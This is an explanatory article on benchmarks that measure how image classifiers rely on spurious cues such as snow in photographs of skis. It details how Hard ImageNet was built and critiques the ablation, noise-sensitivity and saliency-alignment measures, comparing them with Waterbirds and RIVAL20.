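# Hard ImageNet and other benchmarks for image classifiers that rely on several spurious cues at once

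## Spurious cues and how reliance on a single one is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list. Developers train it on photographs labeled with the correct class, adjusting its parameters until its answers match the labels. The labels don't show which part of the picture is the object, so the classifier can learn to rely on other things that regularly appear with it. A typical photograph of skis also contains snow, a skier and perhaps a row of trees, while the skis fill a thin strip near the bottom edge. A classifier that detects snow will label most such photographs correctly without detecting the skis.

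*Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) examined 15 classes from ImageNet, a standard benchmark for classifiers made up of photographs in 1,000 classes. It ranked the images in each class by how strongly spurious cues appeared in them. A standard network was significantly less accurate on the images where the cues were weakest, and models appeared to rely on snow and skiers to recognise skis. Many benchmarks measure reliance on spurious cues, but most isolate a single cue, and the usual measures come from that simpler case.

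### Cues, shortcuts and reliance

The distinction between core features and spurious cues comes from *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021). A core feature is a visual property that always belongs to the object, such as the long, narrow shape of a ski. A spurious cue tends to occur with the object but is not part of it, such as the snow in photographs of skis. The paper's example is the fingers in photographs of the class "band aid".

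*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses "shortcut" for a model's decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. An example is labeling an image "ski" because it contains snow, which is the spurious cue. This rule fails on skis in a garage and on a snowy street with no skis. Reliance is the degree to which a model's prediction depends on a spurious cue. A dataset can be full of snow without a given classifier relying on it. Reliance can't be observed directly in a network, so each benchmark measures a proxy for it.

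Standard training, which the technical literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the parameters θ with the lowest average error over the n training images:

θ̂ = arg min (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Every image has the same weight. If snow appears in 95 of every 100 ski photographs and in few other photographs, a rule based on snow brings the average error close to its minimum, and the five exceptions add little to it.

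The shape of the ski predicts the label at least as well as snow does, so the average alone does not explain why a network would rely on snow. The usual explanation is that snow is easier to learn. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, attributes the preference to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find the simpler of two adequate rules. It adds that models tend to rely on the cue when the object's own features are noisier. Skis are thin and often half buried, whereas snow covers a large, uniform area.

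Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a toy task in which a small network had to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location rather than shape. Location, shape and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) are each enough to classify the training images. Finding out which of these a network uses requires images on which they give different answers, so a test set from the same source as the training set is not enough.

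A cue that predicts well in training may thus fail on later images taken in different circumstances. *Navigating Shortcuts* separates correlations that hold in the world, such as between waterbirds and water, from those that arise in the sampling, such as when only the waterbird photographs happen to carry a photographer's signature. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that worked on X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's pneumonia rate. Collecting more data does not reliably fix this, because most additional photographs of skis, for example, would also show snow.

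### What "spurious" means

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link between the two variables. It arises by coincidence or because a third variable affects both. Machine-learning researchers seldom use this definition. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed the literature and found very few papers with a formal causal definition. Researchers instead judged a correlation by its relevance to the task, whether it generalises to new data, whether a person would use it, or the harm it might do. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, call features spurious because their link to the label tends to change when the data shift.

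A cue can be spurious in one of these senses but not in another. Snow accompanies skis in most countries and most years, so the link is fairly stable, but snow is not part of a ski. Skin texture is part of an elephant, yet Geirhos and colleagues count it as shortcut learning when networks label a picture of a cat as an elephant because the cat has an elephant's skin texture.

From here on, "spurious" means "not part of the object". Singla and Feizi use the word this way, and Hard ImageNet builds on their definition. A person can usually apply it by looking at the picture. The definition excludes texture, and calling a cue spurious does not imply that using it is a mistake. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of generated images, likewise accepts some use of context because people use it too, and considers a cue harmful when it is enough to trigger a class with the object absent.

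### Waterbirds

The most direct way to separate an object from a cue is to control both. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) did this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* with Waterbirds, a dataset that researchers still use widely. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted each one onto a new scene. The water scenes show ocean or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. Seabirds and waterfowl are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". The model must classify the bird, and the background is the spurious cue.

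A group is all images that share a class and the same combination of cue values. Here the background is the only cue, so two classes and two backgrounds give four groups. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so for waterbirds water is the common value of the cue and land is the uncommon one. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, list the group sizes: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water.

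In the test set, Sagawa and colleagues instead divided each class equally between the two backgrounds, so that the rare groups would have enough images for a reliable estimate of accuracy. *SwordBench* (2026) counts 642 waterbirds on water in the test set, which leaves the same number on land. At the training ratio, there would be about 64 on land, and a measured accuracy of 60% on them would have a standard error of roughly 6 percentage points instead of 2.

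Two numbers summarise the result. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Average accuracy, as Sagawa and colleagues define it, is the mean of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the training set. This weighting corrects for the balanced test set, so the average estimates how the model would do on images with the same mix of groups as the training set. An invented example, with training shares close to the real ones, shows the difference.

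| Group | Share of training images | Test images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | 100 | 99 | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 100 | 95 | 95% |

The average accuracy is 0.73 × 99 + 0.04 × 80 + 0.01 × 60 + 0.22 × 95, or about 97.0%. The worst-group accuracy is 60%. If the model classified every waterbird on land correctly, the average would rise by only 0.4 points. A model that used only the background would still average 95%, with a worst-group accuracy of zero. Some papers instead report the share of test images classified correctly, which is 334 out of 400 here, or 83.5%. Roder and Schweighofer do so because some of their training sets lack whole groups, while *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) weights each group by its share of the training set. Averages from different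 papers are therefore not always comparable.

Real results are similar to the invented ones. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common type of image network, with the standard method and got an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The network had fitted the training images of all four groups perfectly, including the exceptions, but it hadn't learned a rule that worked on new exceptions. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports a more recent run with 97.3% accuracy on landbirds on land and 56.5% on waterbirds on land.

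Worst-group accuracy is sensitive to training details, though. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped standard training after one pass through the data, it was 6.7%, and with a strong penalty on large parameters it was 21.3%. Average accuracy was still 93.8% and 95.7%, respectively. Roder and Schweighofer, also using a ResNet-50 and standard training, reached 74.9% on the worst group. They then removed the 240 training images with uncommon backgrounds, about 5% of the set, which lowered it to 33.4%. Comparisons of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds are therefore safe only within one experimental set-up.

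Worst-group accuracy is also a proxy, because factors other than reliance on the background can lower it. One is having only 56 images to learn from, and another is wrong labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) points out that some of the dataset's labels are wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) adds results on a corrected version.

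*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) gives more direct evidence that the background matters. It tested a trained Waterbirds model on 1,000 test images with only the region outside the bird visible. Accuracy was still 90.6% for landbirds on land and 97.3% for waterbirds on water. For the uncommon pairings it was 30.3% and 34.5%, well below the 50% expected by chance, so the background was leading the model to the wrong class. With only the bird visible, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.5% to 78.1%, while accuracy on the common pairings fell by about nine points each. The bird outlines came from the model's own processing and may be imperfect, but the results are consistent with reliance on the background.

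Waterbirds results may not extend to other data. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, hold that such a benchmark should at least make standard training fail on some group, which Waterbirds does. But they also found that the best training method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. Waterbirds tests only one combination of the three factors that they say determine how much difficulty a cue creates: how often the cue occurs with the class, how easily the model can learn the cue, and how easily it can learn the class itself.

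### What the design presupposes

Waterbirds can measure reliance on background because it was designed to vary that cue, with birds pasted onto as many mismatched backgrounds as needed. The ski photographs were not staged, and snow, skiers and trees appear in them together, so a classifier may use any or all of these cues. If it fails on a pair of skis leaning against a garage wall, the missing snow and the missing skier are equally good explanations.

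Worst-group accuracy also requires a label for the cue on every test image. The training method studied by Sagawa and colleagues, which minimises the worst group's loss, requires one on every training image too, which Ye and colleagues call a strong assumption. In Waterbirds these labels are known from the start, because the images were made by pasting birds onto chosen backgrounds. An ImageNet photograph of skis is labelled "ski", but its surroundings are not labelled. Singla and Feizi note that listing possible cues and labelling them by hand does not scale to ImageNet. In their partly automated search of 232 of the 1,000 classes, crowd workers inspected 1,160 features that a network had learned and judged 160 of them, spread over 93 classes, to be spurious. A yes-or-no label can also be too coarse, because a ski photograph may show a whole white slope or only a patch of slush. Moayeri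 and colleagues ranked images by the strength of their cues, and had people outline the object instead of labelling what surrounds it.

The third assumption is that there are two classes. In Waterbirds, a misleading background can only make a classifier mistake a landbird for a waterbird or the reverse. In ImageNet, a classifier can mistake a ski for any of 999 other classes. Snow is common in images of dog sleds as well as skis, and skis lying on grass could be mistaken for any class that often appears on grass. The groups also become very small. ImageNet has about 50 validation images for each class in Hard ImageNet, and perhaps a handful of those for "ski" show skis without snow. The lowest accuracy among a thousand groups of that size would depend a good deal on chance. If there is a second cue, the lowest group accuracy also does not identify which of the two cues caused the errors.

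## How Hard ImageNet was built

Hard ImageNet fills a gap in Salient ImageNet, a larger dataset that Singla and Feizi built to mark which pixels of a photograph show the object and which show a spurious cue. Their method took the markings from the inner workings of a trained network rather than from people drawing by hand. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the dataset from 232 classes to all 1,000, but in 15 of them the method found nothing that belonged to the object, so it could not mark the object. Moayeri and colleagues then paid people to outline the objects in those 15 classes.

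### Selecting the classes

The network was a ResNet-50 that had gone through adversarial training, which uses images with small changes chosen to make the network fail so that it becomes harder to fool. Singla and Feizi chose this network because earlier work had found that single neurons in such networks often respond to something a person can name.

The penultimate layer of this network, the one just before the class scores, turns an image into 2,048 numbers, called neural features. Each class has a weight for every feature, and the score of the class is a weighted sum of the features. The importance of feature j for class i is its average contribution to that sum:

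importance = r̄ⱼ(i) × wᵢⱼ

Here r̄ⱼ(i) is the mean value of the feature over the training images that the network assigns to class i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight. A feature with a mean of 2.0 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6, while one with a mean of 0.5 and a weight of 0.8 contributes only 0.4. Singla and Feizi kept the five most important features for each class. An earlier method had picked the features that best predicted the network's mistakes. But a network that labels every ski photograph correctly because of the snow makes no mistakes on skis, so the earlier method would overlook the snow.

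Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then judged what each feature detects. They saw the five images that activated the feature most, each with a heatmap of the pixels responsible and a "feature attack", a copy of the image altered to amplify whatever the feature responds to. In one case the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the feature attack showed that the feature responded to the wires. Five workers decided whether each feature showed the main object, a separate object or the background. The feature counted as core if at least three chose the main object, and as spurious otherwise.

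Some majorities were narrow. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the votes on one feature for the alpine ibex, a wild goat. Two workers said the feature showed the ibex, two said the background and one said a separate object, so the feature counts as spurious by three votes to two.

The workers judged 5,000 class-feature pairs and labeled 4,370 core and 630 spurious. Singla and colleagues report at least one spurious feature in 357 classes. Hard ImageNet consists of the 15 classes in which all five features were spurious: balance beam, baseball player, dog sled, hockey puck, horizontal bar (the gymnastic apparatus), howler monkey, miniskirt, patio, seat belt, ski, snorkel, space bar, sunglasses, swimming cap and volleyball.

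If the 630 spurious pairs were scattered at random over the 1,000 classes, the probability that at least one class would have five of them would be about 3%. One reason they cluster is that several features of a class can detect the same thing, so a class can have fewer spurious cues than spurious features. The five spurious features for dog sled respond to trees, dogs, dogs, dogs in snow, and trees. That makes two cues, or three if snow is counted separately, though it appears only in combination with dogs.

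The votes also depended on where the workers thought the object ended. A dog sled is named for the dogs that pull it, but they are not part of the sled. The features for patio respond to windows, a house, furniture, window frames and patio chairs, and the furniture arguably belongs to the patio.

### Outlining the objects

Mechanical Turk workers also drew the outlines. To pass the qualifying exam, a worker had to outline the object in one image from each of the 15 classes and reach an overlap of at least 0.65 with the correct outlines. The overlap score, intersection over union, is the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside at least one of them. Moayeri and colleagues note that the threshold in Pascal VOC, a well-known object detection contest, is 0.5. Workers who passed received the exam answers and advice on common errors before they started.

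During the main work, 10% of the validation images and 5% of the training images that workers received were attention checks, for which the researchers already had a correct outline. The mean overlap between the workers' outlines and the correct ones was 0.76, which means that two outlines of equal area would each cover about 86% of the other. The researchers removed workers who did very badly on the checks and had other workers redo their images.

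A small drawing error lowers the score more for thin objects. If a worker draws a ten-pixel-wide strip two pixels too far to one side, the overlap falls to 8/12, or 0.67. The same error on an object 100 pixels wide leaves it at 0.96. For skis and balance beams, an overlap of 0.76 may therefore reflect errors of only a pixel or two.

The finished dataset keeps ImageNet's split between training and validation, with 19,097 training images and 750 validation images (50 per class). Each validation image has five outlines, and a pixel belongs to the final mask if most of them include it. Nearly all the outlines agreed closely with the final mask, but a few had almost no overlap with it, presumably because the worker had outlined the wrong thing. The majority vote corrects such errors in the validation set, but the training masks had no such vote and are probably less accurate.

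Hand-drawn masks have an advantage over the automatic ones that Salient ImageNet supplies for other classes. Singla and colleagues found that their automatic core masks often missed part of the object, so they enlarged the masks before using them in tests. A test that hides the object needs a complete mask, because a classifier could still recognize the class from any part left visible. However, the masks in Hard ImageNet separate only the object from everything else, so in a ski photograph the snow, the skier and the trees all fall into the same region.

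### Ranking the images

To estimate how strong the spurious cues are in each image, which the masks do not show, Moayeri and colleagues used the adversarially trained network again. For each class, they ranked the training images by the value of each of the class's five features, averaged each image's five ranks, and sorted the images by that average. This step needed no further human judgement because the workers had already found all five features to be spurious.

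They looked at the two ends of the ranking for three classes:

- **Ski:** the comparison pointed to snow and skiers as the cues.
- **Snorkel:** the images at the bottom lacked people and water.
- **Howler monkey:** the images at the bottom lacked trees, while those at the top all showed the animal from below, against trees and sky.

Moayeri and colleagues suggest that viewpoint may be a spurious cue for howler monkeys. A viewpoint isn't a set of pixels, so nobody can outline or cover it. Singla and Feizi had warned that their method might miss cues that a heatmap cannot show, such as gender and race. Comparing whole photographs from the two ends of a ranking can reveal such a cue, but it doesn't prove that a network uses it.

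An average rank also doesn't show which cues are present. Suppose the dog sled class has 1,000 images, and rank 1 means the strongest response to a feature. The table gives invented ranks for two very different photographs.

| Feature responds to | Dogs pulling a sled on a beach | Empty sled in a snowy forest |
|---|---|---|
| Trees | 900 | 50 |
| Dogs | 50 | 900 |
| Dogs | 60 | 950 |
| Dogs in snow | 600 | 600 |
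| Trees | 950 | 60 |
| **Average rank** | **512** | **512** |

Both images are in the middle of the ranking, although one has only the dogs and the other only the trees. The average also gives the cues unequal weight. Three of the five features respond to dogs and two to trees, so an image moves further down the ranking for lacking dogs than for lacking trees. If each feature ranks an image at 100 when its cue is present and at 900 when it is absent, an image that lacks only dogs averages 580 and one that lacks only trees averages 420.

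*Hard ImageNet Dataset*, the dataset's web page by Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, offers an object mask for every image and a rank for every training image. The dataset doesn't label which cues appear in each image, so a researcher who wants the ski photographs with snow but no skier has to find them by eye or with another tool.

The individual features are a partial substitute, because anyone can run the network again and sort the dog sled images by one of the dog features alone, though no feature separates the snow from the dogs. The Salient ImageNet website also provides 6,405,835 soft masks, in which every pixel has a value between 0 and 1. There are five masks, one per feature, for each of about 1.28 million images. But Singla and colleagues rescale each feature's map to run from 0 to 1, so even a dog feature's mask highlights some region in a photograph without dogs.

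The evidence is also weaker for the low end of the rankings than for the high end. Singla and colleagues checked whether each feature kept responding to the same thing beyond the five images that the workers had first seen. They showed workers 15 images from the 260 with the highest values, which make up about a fifth of the class. The feature passed for 96.5% of the core pairs but only 86.8% of the spurious ones. The check did not cover the bottom four-fifths of each class, which include the images that are supposed to lack the cue.

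### Spuriosity Rankings

Wang and colleagues extended the rankings to all 357 classes with at least one spurious feature. They call the strength of the cues in an image its spuriosity and calculate it as follows:

spuriosity(x, c) = (1/|S(c)|) Σ (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ꜀)/σᵢ꜀

The sum runs over S(c), the spurious features of class c. The value of feature i for image x is rᵢ(x), and μᵢ꜀ and σᵢ꜀ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature over the class. If a class has only two spurious features, snow and skier, an image that is two standard deviations above the mean on snow and one below it on skier has a spuriosity of 0.5. Unlike an average rank, the formula accounts for how far an image is from the others, but it still combines all the cues in one number.

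Wang and colleagues used Waterbirds, where the spurious cue is known, as a check. They kept the features of the adversarially trained network and trained only a new final layer to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Some of the important features responded only to the background. The waterbird images with the lowest values on such a feature showed land, as expected. But land and water backgrounds are easy to tell apart, and the check is weaker evidence about a class with several cues.

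To measure reliance on spurious cues, Wang and colleagues defined the spurious gap of a class as the accuracy on its ten validation images with the highest spuriosity minus the accuracy on the ten with the lowest. They tested 89 networks, and all did worse on the low-spuriosity images, by 10 to 30 percentage points on average over the classes. The variance of the gap was about three times as large between classes as between networks. Networks also tended to have large gaps in the same classes, with a mean correlation of 0.69 between pairs of networks. Wang and colleagues conclude that this reliance depends far more on the training data than on the training method.

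The correlation is weaker support for this conclusion than it looks. Every network was tested on the same 20 images in each class, so a few blurred or mislabeled ones would shift all the gaps together. Almost all the networks had also learned from ImageNet, so the comparison barely varied the training data. The main exception, CLIP, does fit the conclusion. This family of models learns from a different and larger collection of captioned images, and it had the weakest correlation with the other networks when used without further training on ImageNet.

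In 15.7% of the classes the gap was negative, so the networks did better when the cues were weak. For the class "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2 percentage points lower on the high-spuriosity images. The main cue for a car wheel is the body of a car, which is also a core feature of ImageNet's several car classes. Such conflicts can happen often, since 63.8% of the spurious features are core features of some other class. For example, Singla and colleagues show a feature, probably for mountains, that is spurious for "ski" and core for "volcano" and "valley".

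Some of these errors reflect problems with the labels. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the high-spuriosity validation images contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of the low-spuriosity ones. A network that predicts "car" for a photograph of a car and its wheels has identified an object in the image. Wang and colleagues therefore propose using negative gaps to find doubtful labels. They also use the rankings to choose images for retraining.

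### The effect of selecting through one network

Moayeri and colleagues argue that the 15 classes probably contain the strongest spurious cues in ImageNet, because the network relied on cues most heavily in those classes. In a disclaimer, they say they are claiming only that strong cues exist in these classes, not that the cues are the strongest or that networks ignore cues in other classes.

The disclaimer is needed because the selection counted features without measuring their strength. A class with one overwhelming spurious cue would have been excluded if its fifth feature was a minor core one, while a class whose sixth feature was core could still qualify. Where the workers split three to two, one different vote would have kept the class out.

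The choice of network matters too. Singla and colleagues compared 42 networks on a scale where a higher score means more dependence on the object relative to its surroundings. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 46.4, while a ResNet-50 with the same kind of adversarial training as the selecting network scored 30.9. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) had found the same tendency with a smaller set of images in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds*. Some of the 15 classes may therefore have qualified because the selecting network makes little use of objects that an ordinary one would use. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the network may miss core features, but consider this acceptable when the aim is to find spurious ones.

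The selection is probably not entirely an artefact, because other networks showed the same pattern. Moayeri and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 and a transformer, which has a different design, also relied on the surroundings more in these classes than in a set of typical ones. The correlated gaps in *Spuriosity Rankings* are further evidence, with the reservations above.

They do not, however, show which cues the selection missed, because all 89 networks were tested only on cues drawn from one network and five features per class. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only a subset of cues. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus (2023) used a different method and found cues that an earlier study had missed, including bird feeders for hummingbirds, graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus for koalas. Four ImageNet models still assigned photographs from the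 web to these classes when they showed the cue without the object. None of the three classes is in Hard ImageNet.

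## Tests that remove or corrupt the object

The masks in Hard ImageNet let a researcher change the object without changing its surroundings, or the reverse. Moayeri and colleagues used them for three measures of reliance on spurious cues. Ablation measures how often the network still predicts the object's class when the object is hidden. Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) compares the harm from noise on the object with the harm from noise on the background. Saliency alignment measures how much the mask overlaps the region that appears to have driven the prediction.

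These tests need a baseline, because an accuracy of 60% with the object hidden is remarkable only if ordinary classes score much lower. The baseline was RIVAL10, a dataset that Moayeri, Pope and colleagues made from 20 ImageNet classes for *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds*. It has two classes for each of ten everyday categories, such as bird, car, cat, ship and truck, and people outlined the object in every photograph. When a network chooses among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the 20 classes stay separate and the dataset is called RIVAL20. The comparison used only photographs from ImageNet's validation split, because the networks had seen some of RIVAL10's test photographs in training.

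### Ablation

Moayeri and colleagues hid the object in three ways. The first paints the object grey, which leaves its silhouette visible. The second paints over the whole bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle around the object, which hides the shape and some of the background. The third fills the box with a neighbouring piece of the same photograph, repeated if the piece is too small, so snow may replace a ski. If a photograph shows several objects of the class, each gets its own box, which preserves more background than one large box would.

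The score is the percentage of altered photographs that a network still assigns to the original class. The table shows this score and the accuracy on unaltered photographs for four networks that were trained on ImageNet and chose among all 1,000 classes.

| Network | Dataset | Unaltered | Grey object | Grey box | Neighbouring tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | Hard ImageNet | 80.59% | 61.19% | 59.97% | 59.30% |
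| Swin | RIVAL20 | 86.96% | 30.13% | 25.18% | 18.50% |
| ConViT | Hard ImageNet | 79.92% | 60.11% | 59.97% | 55.93% |
| ConViT | RIVAL20 | 85.74% | 21.64% | 25.28% | 16.68% |
| DenseNet-161 | Hard ImageNet | 57.68% | 37.06% | 30.05% | 29.65% |
| DenseNet-161 | RIVAL20 | 78.67% | 7.58% | 3.03% | 2.73% |
| VGG16 | Hard ImageNet | 71.83% | 46.63% | 41.37% | 42.86% |
| VGG16 | RIVAL20 | 76.74% | 6.88% | 3.03% | 3.44% |

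Swin and ConViT are transformers, which split an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. DenseNet-161 and VGG16 are convolutional networks, which build up from small neighbourhoods of pixels. With the object painted grey, Swin retained 76% of its original accuracy on Hard ImageNet, compared with 35% on RIVAL20. VGG16 retained 65% on Hard ImageNet and 9% on RIVAL20. All four networks were less accurate on the unaltered Hard ImageNet photographs than on the RIVAL20 ones, so easier photographs do not explain why accuracy held up better on Hard ImageNet.

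Moayeri and colleagues also fine-tuned two networks by training a new final layer that chooses among only the 15 Hard ImageNet classes. A small DeiT, another transformer, reached 96.79% on unaltered photographs and 84.22%, 80.48% and 81.15% under the three ablations. The corresponding figures for a ResNet-50 were 94.25%, 75.94%, 69.39% and 67.38%. Guessing would give 6.7%. These scores are higher partly because the networks had fewer classes to choose from. If the sled is missing from a photograph of harnessed dogs on snow, "dog sled" is still the only one of the 15 classes that fits.

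The same complaint applies, less strongly, to the full 1,000 classes. A network has to give every photograph some class, and "ski" may be the most sensible label for a skier on a slope even after the skis are removed. Moayeri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the network's confidence, the probability it assigns to the original class, which could fall sharply even if the prediction stayed the same. But average confidence, like accuracy, fell far less on Hard ImageNet than on RIVAL10.

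This is only a partial answer, because the probabilities add up to one. Whatever "ski" loses must go to other classes, and few ImageNet classes fit an empty pair of boots on a ski slope any better. Ablation shows that the surroundings are enough for the prediction, but a network could rely on them when the object is missing and still give the object more weight when it is visible.

Ablated images also look unlike anything in the training data. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, discuss the resulting error, missingness bias, in which the network reacts to the filler rather than to the absence of what it covers. In their examples, a ResNet-50 labeled a partly masked panda a soccer ball and a partly masked hen a spotlight. Such errors lower accuracy after ablation, so on Hard ImageNet they would hide some of the reliance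 on the surroundings. They could, however, exaggerate the gap between Hard ImageNet and RIVAL10, because the objects in RIVAL10 are larger and leave more grey behind. But the tile uses no grey, and for Swin it produced the widest gap of the three, at 41 percentage points.

The silhouette is a more serious problem for the first form of the test. In *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024) trained a ConvNeXt V2, a newer convolutional network, on Hard ImageNet photographs with the object masked out but its silhouette still visible. The network classified 97.84% of similarly masked test photographs correctly, slightly more than the 97.33% for a network trained and tested on whole photographs. It still scored 73.94% on a test set they made with constant backgrounds, where the silhouette is presumably the main clue left once the object is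 masked.

Painting over the whole box removes most of the information in the object's outline, though a long, flat box at the bottom of a keyboard still suggests a space bar. For the fine-tuned DeiT, greying out the box instead of just the object lowered the score by only 3.7 points, and some of that loss must come from the extra background that the box covers. So although the outline can identify many of these objects, the high scores on Hard ImageNet do not depend on it.

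The four networks in the table are from 2021 or earlier, and scores for current models on the original three measures are hard to find. The closest equivalents come from a revised paper by Janouskova and colleagues, which added SigLIP2, a 2025 model that matches images with text. Without training on the dataset, SigLIP2 identified 95.33% of the whole photographs, 93.47% of those with the object masked out and 92.80% of crops around the object. These figures are not directly comparable with Swin's 61.19%, because SigLIP2 apparently had only the 15 class names to choose from and the masked objects' outlines were visible. They suggest that larger models trained on more data can still recognise the usual setting of a ski or a snorkel about as well as the object itself.

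### Relative foreground sensitivity

RFS keeps the object in the picture. The procedure adds random noise to the pixels inside the mask and measures accuracy, then does the same for the pixels outside. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues chose Gaussian noise, which makes a region grainy without erasing its content. With a_fg as the accuracy under noise on the object (the foreground) and a_bg as the accuracy under noise on the background, the definition is:

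RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā)), where ā = (a_fg + a_bg)/2

If accuracy is 0.50 with noise on the background and 0.70 with noise on the object, the mean ā is 0.60 and the smaller of ā and 1 − ā is 0.40. RFS is then (0.50 − 0.70)/(2 × 0.40), or −0.25. The negative sign means that noise on the background lowered accuracy more. The denominator is the largest possible gap between two accuracies with the same mean (here 1.00 − 0.20 = 0.80), so RFS always lies between −1 and 1.

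The division makes it possible to compare a network that is robust to noise with one that is not. It also magnifies small gaps between accuracies close to 1. Accuracies of 0.98 and 0.94 give an RFS of 0.5, while 0.62 and 0.58 give 0.05. On the 750 validation photographs of Hard ImageNet, both gaps amount to 30 photographs. An RFS near zero is ambiguous, because noise on either region may have lowered accuracy a great deal or hardly at all.

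The next table gives RFS at a noise level of 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the saliency alignment of the same four networks.

| Network | RFS, Hard ImageNet | RFS, RIVAL20 | Alignment, Hard ImageNet | Alignment, RIVAL20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | −0.01 | 0.44 | 4.28% | 6.64% |
| ConViT | −0.12 | 0.31 | 22.37% | 35.89% |
| DenseNet-161 | −0.26 | 0.40 | 18.10% | 43.95% |
| VGG16 | −0.53 | 0.80 | 16.80% | 30.08% |

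On RIVAL20, noise on the object lowered every network's accuracy more than noise on the background did. The reverse was true on Hard ImageNet, although the difference was negligible for Swin. VGG16's RFS changed the most, from 0.80 on RIVAL20 to −0.53 on Hard ImageNet. If its mean accuracy under noise on Hard ImageNet had been 30%, for example, that score would mean about 46% accuracy with noise on the object and 14% with noise on the background.

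RFS and ablation give consistent results for the datasets but not for the networks. The two measures rank the four networks' reliance on the surroundings in almost opposite orders. Swin kept the most accuracy without the object, which suggests the strongest reliance on the surroundings, yet its RFS suggests the weakest. A claim that one network relies on spurious cues less than another can therefore depend on the measure used. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Swin copes better with any kind of image damage, whether grey paint or noise.

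The size of the object also affects its RFS, in a direction that depends on the type of noise. Suppose a ski covers 5% of a photograph, so the background has 19 times as many pixels. ℓ∞ noise is equally strong on every pixel, so its ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is √19, or about 4.4, times as large on the background as on the ski. This lowers the RFS of small objects. ℓ2 noise has the same ℓ2 norm in both regions, so it is about 4.4 times as strong on each pixel of the ski as on each pixel of the background. This raises the RFS of small objects.

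Moayeri and colleagues used both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise because their biases are opposite. RFS was substantially lower on Hard ImageNet in nearly all cases, except in fine-tuned networks under weak ℓ2 noise, where the datasets had similar scores. Both kinds of noise gave the same result at higher levels, which is better evidence than either alone because ℓ2 noise is biased against the conclusion. The exact values in the table are less reliable because they appear to come from ℓ∞ noise, which makes small objects look less important.

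The noise level also affects the result. On RIVAL10, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues found that the RFS of transformers rose as the noise became stronger, while that of ResNets hardly changed. On Hard ImageNet, when the noise level rose from 0.25 to 0.5, the RFS of the fine-tuned DeiT instead fell from −0.19 to −0.35, and that of the ResNet-50 fell from −0.18 to −0.27.

### Saliency alignment

The third measure leaves the photograph unaltered and uses GradCAM to produce a heatmap of the regions that contributed to a prediction. GradCAM takes the feature maps from a late layer of the network, weights each one by how strongly the class score responds to it, and adds them up. Moayeri and colleagues kept the part of the heatmap above a threshold of 0.5 and calculated its intersection over union with the object's mask, the same overlap score they had used to check the workers' outlines. A low score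 means that the highlighted area lies mostly outside the object or misses much of it.

All four networks in the table had lower alignment on Hard ImageNet than on RIVAL20. DenseNet-161 had the largest drop, from 43.95% to 18.10%. Moayeri and colleagues also sorted the photographs by alignment and looked at the worst ones. They found heatmaps that covered the gymnast instead of the horizontal bar, the dogs instead of the sled, and the other keys instead of the space bar.

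Swin's scores show why alignment is a doubtful measure of reliance. Its alignment was only 6.64% even on RIVAL20, where its RFS of 0.44 indicates that the object mattered a good deal. GradCAM probably works poorly on this network. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues had already found a milder version of the problem on RIVAL10, where networks with very different RFS had similar average alignment. They concluded that heatmaps may not fully show what a network is sensitive to.

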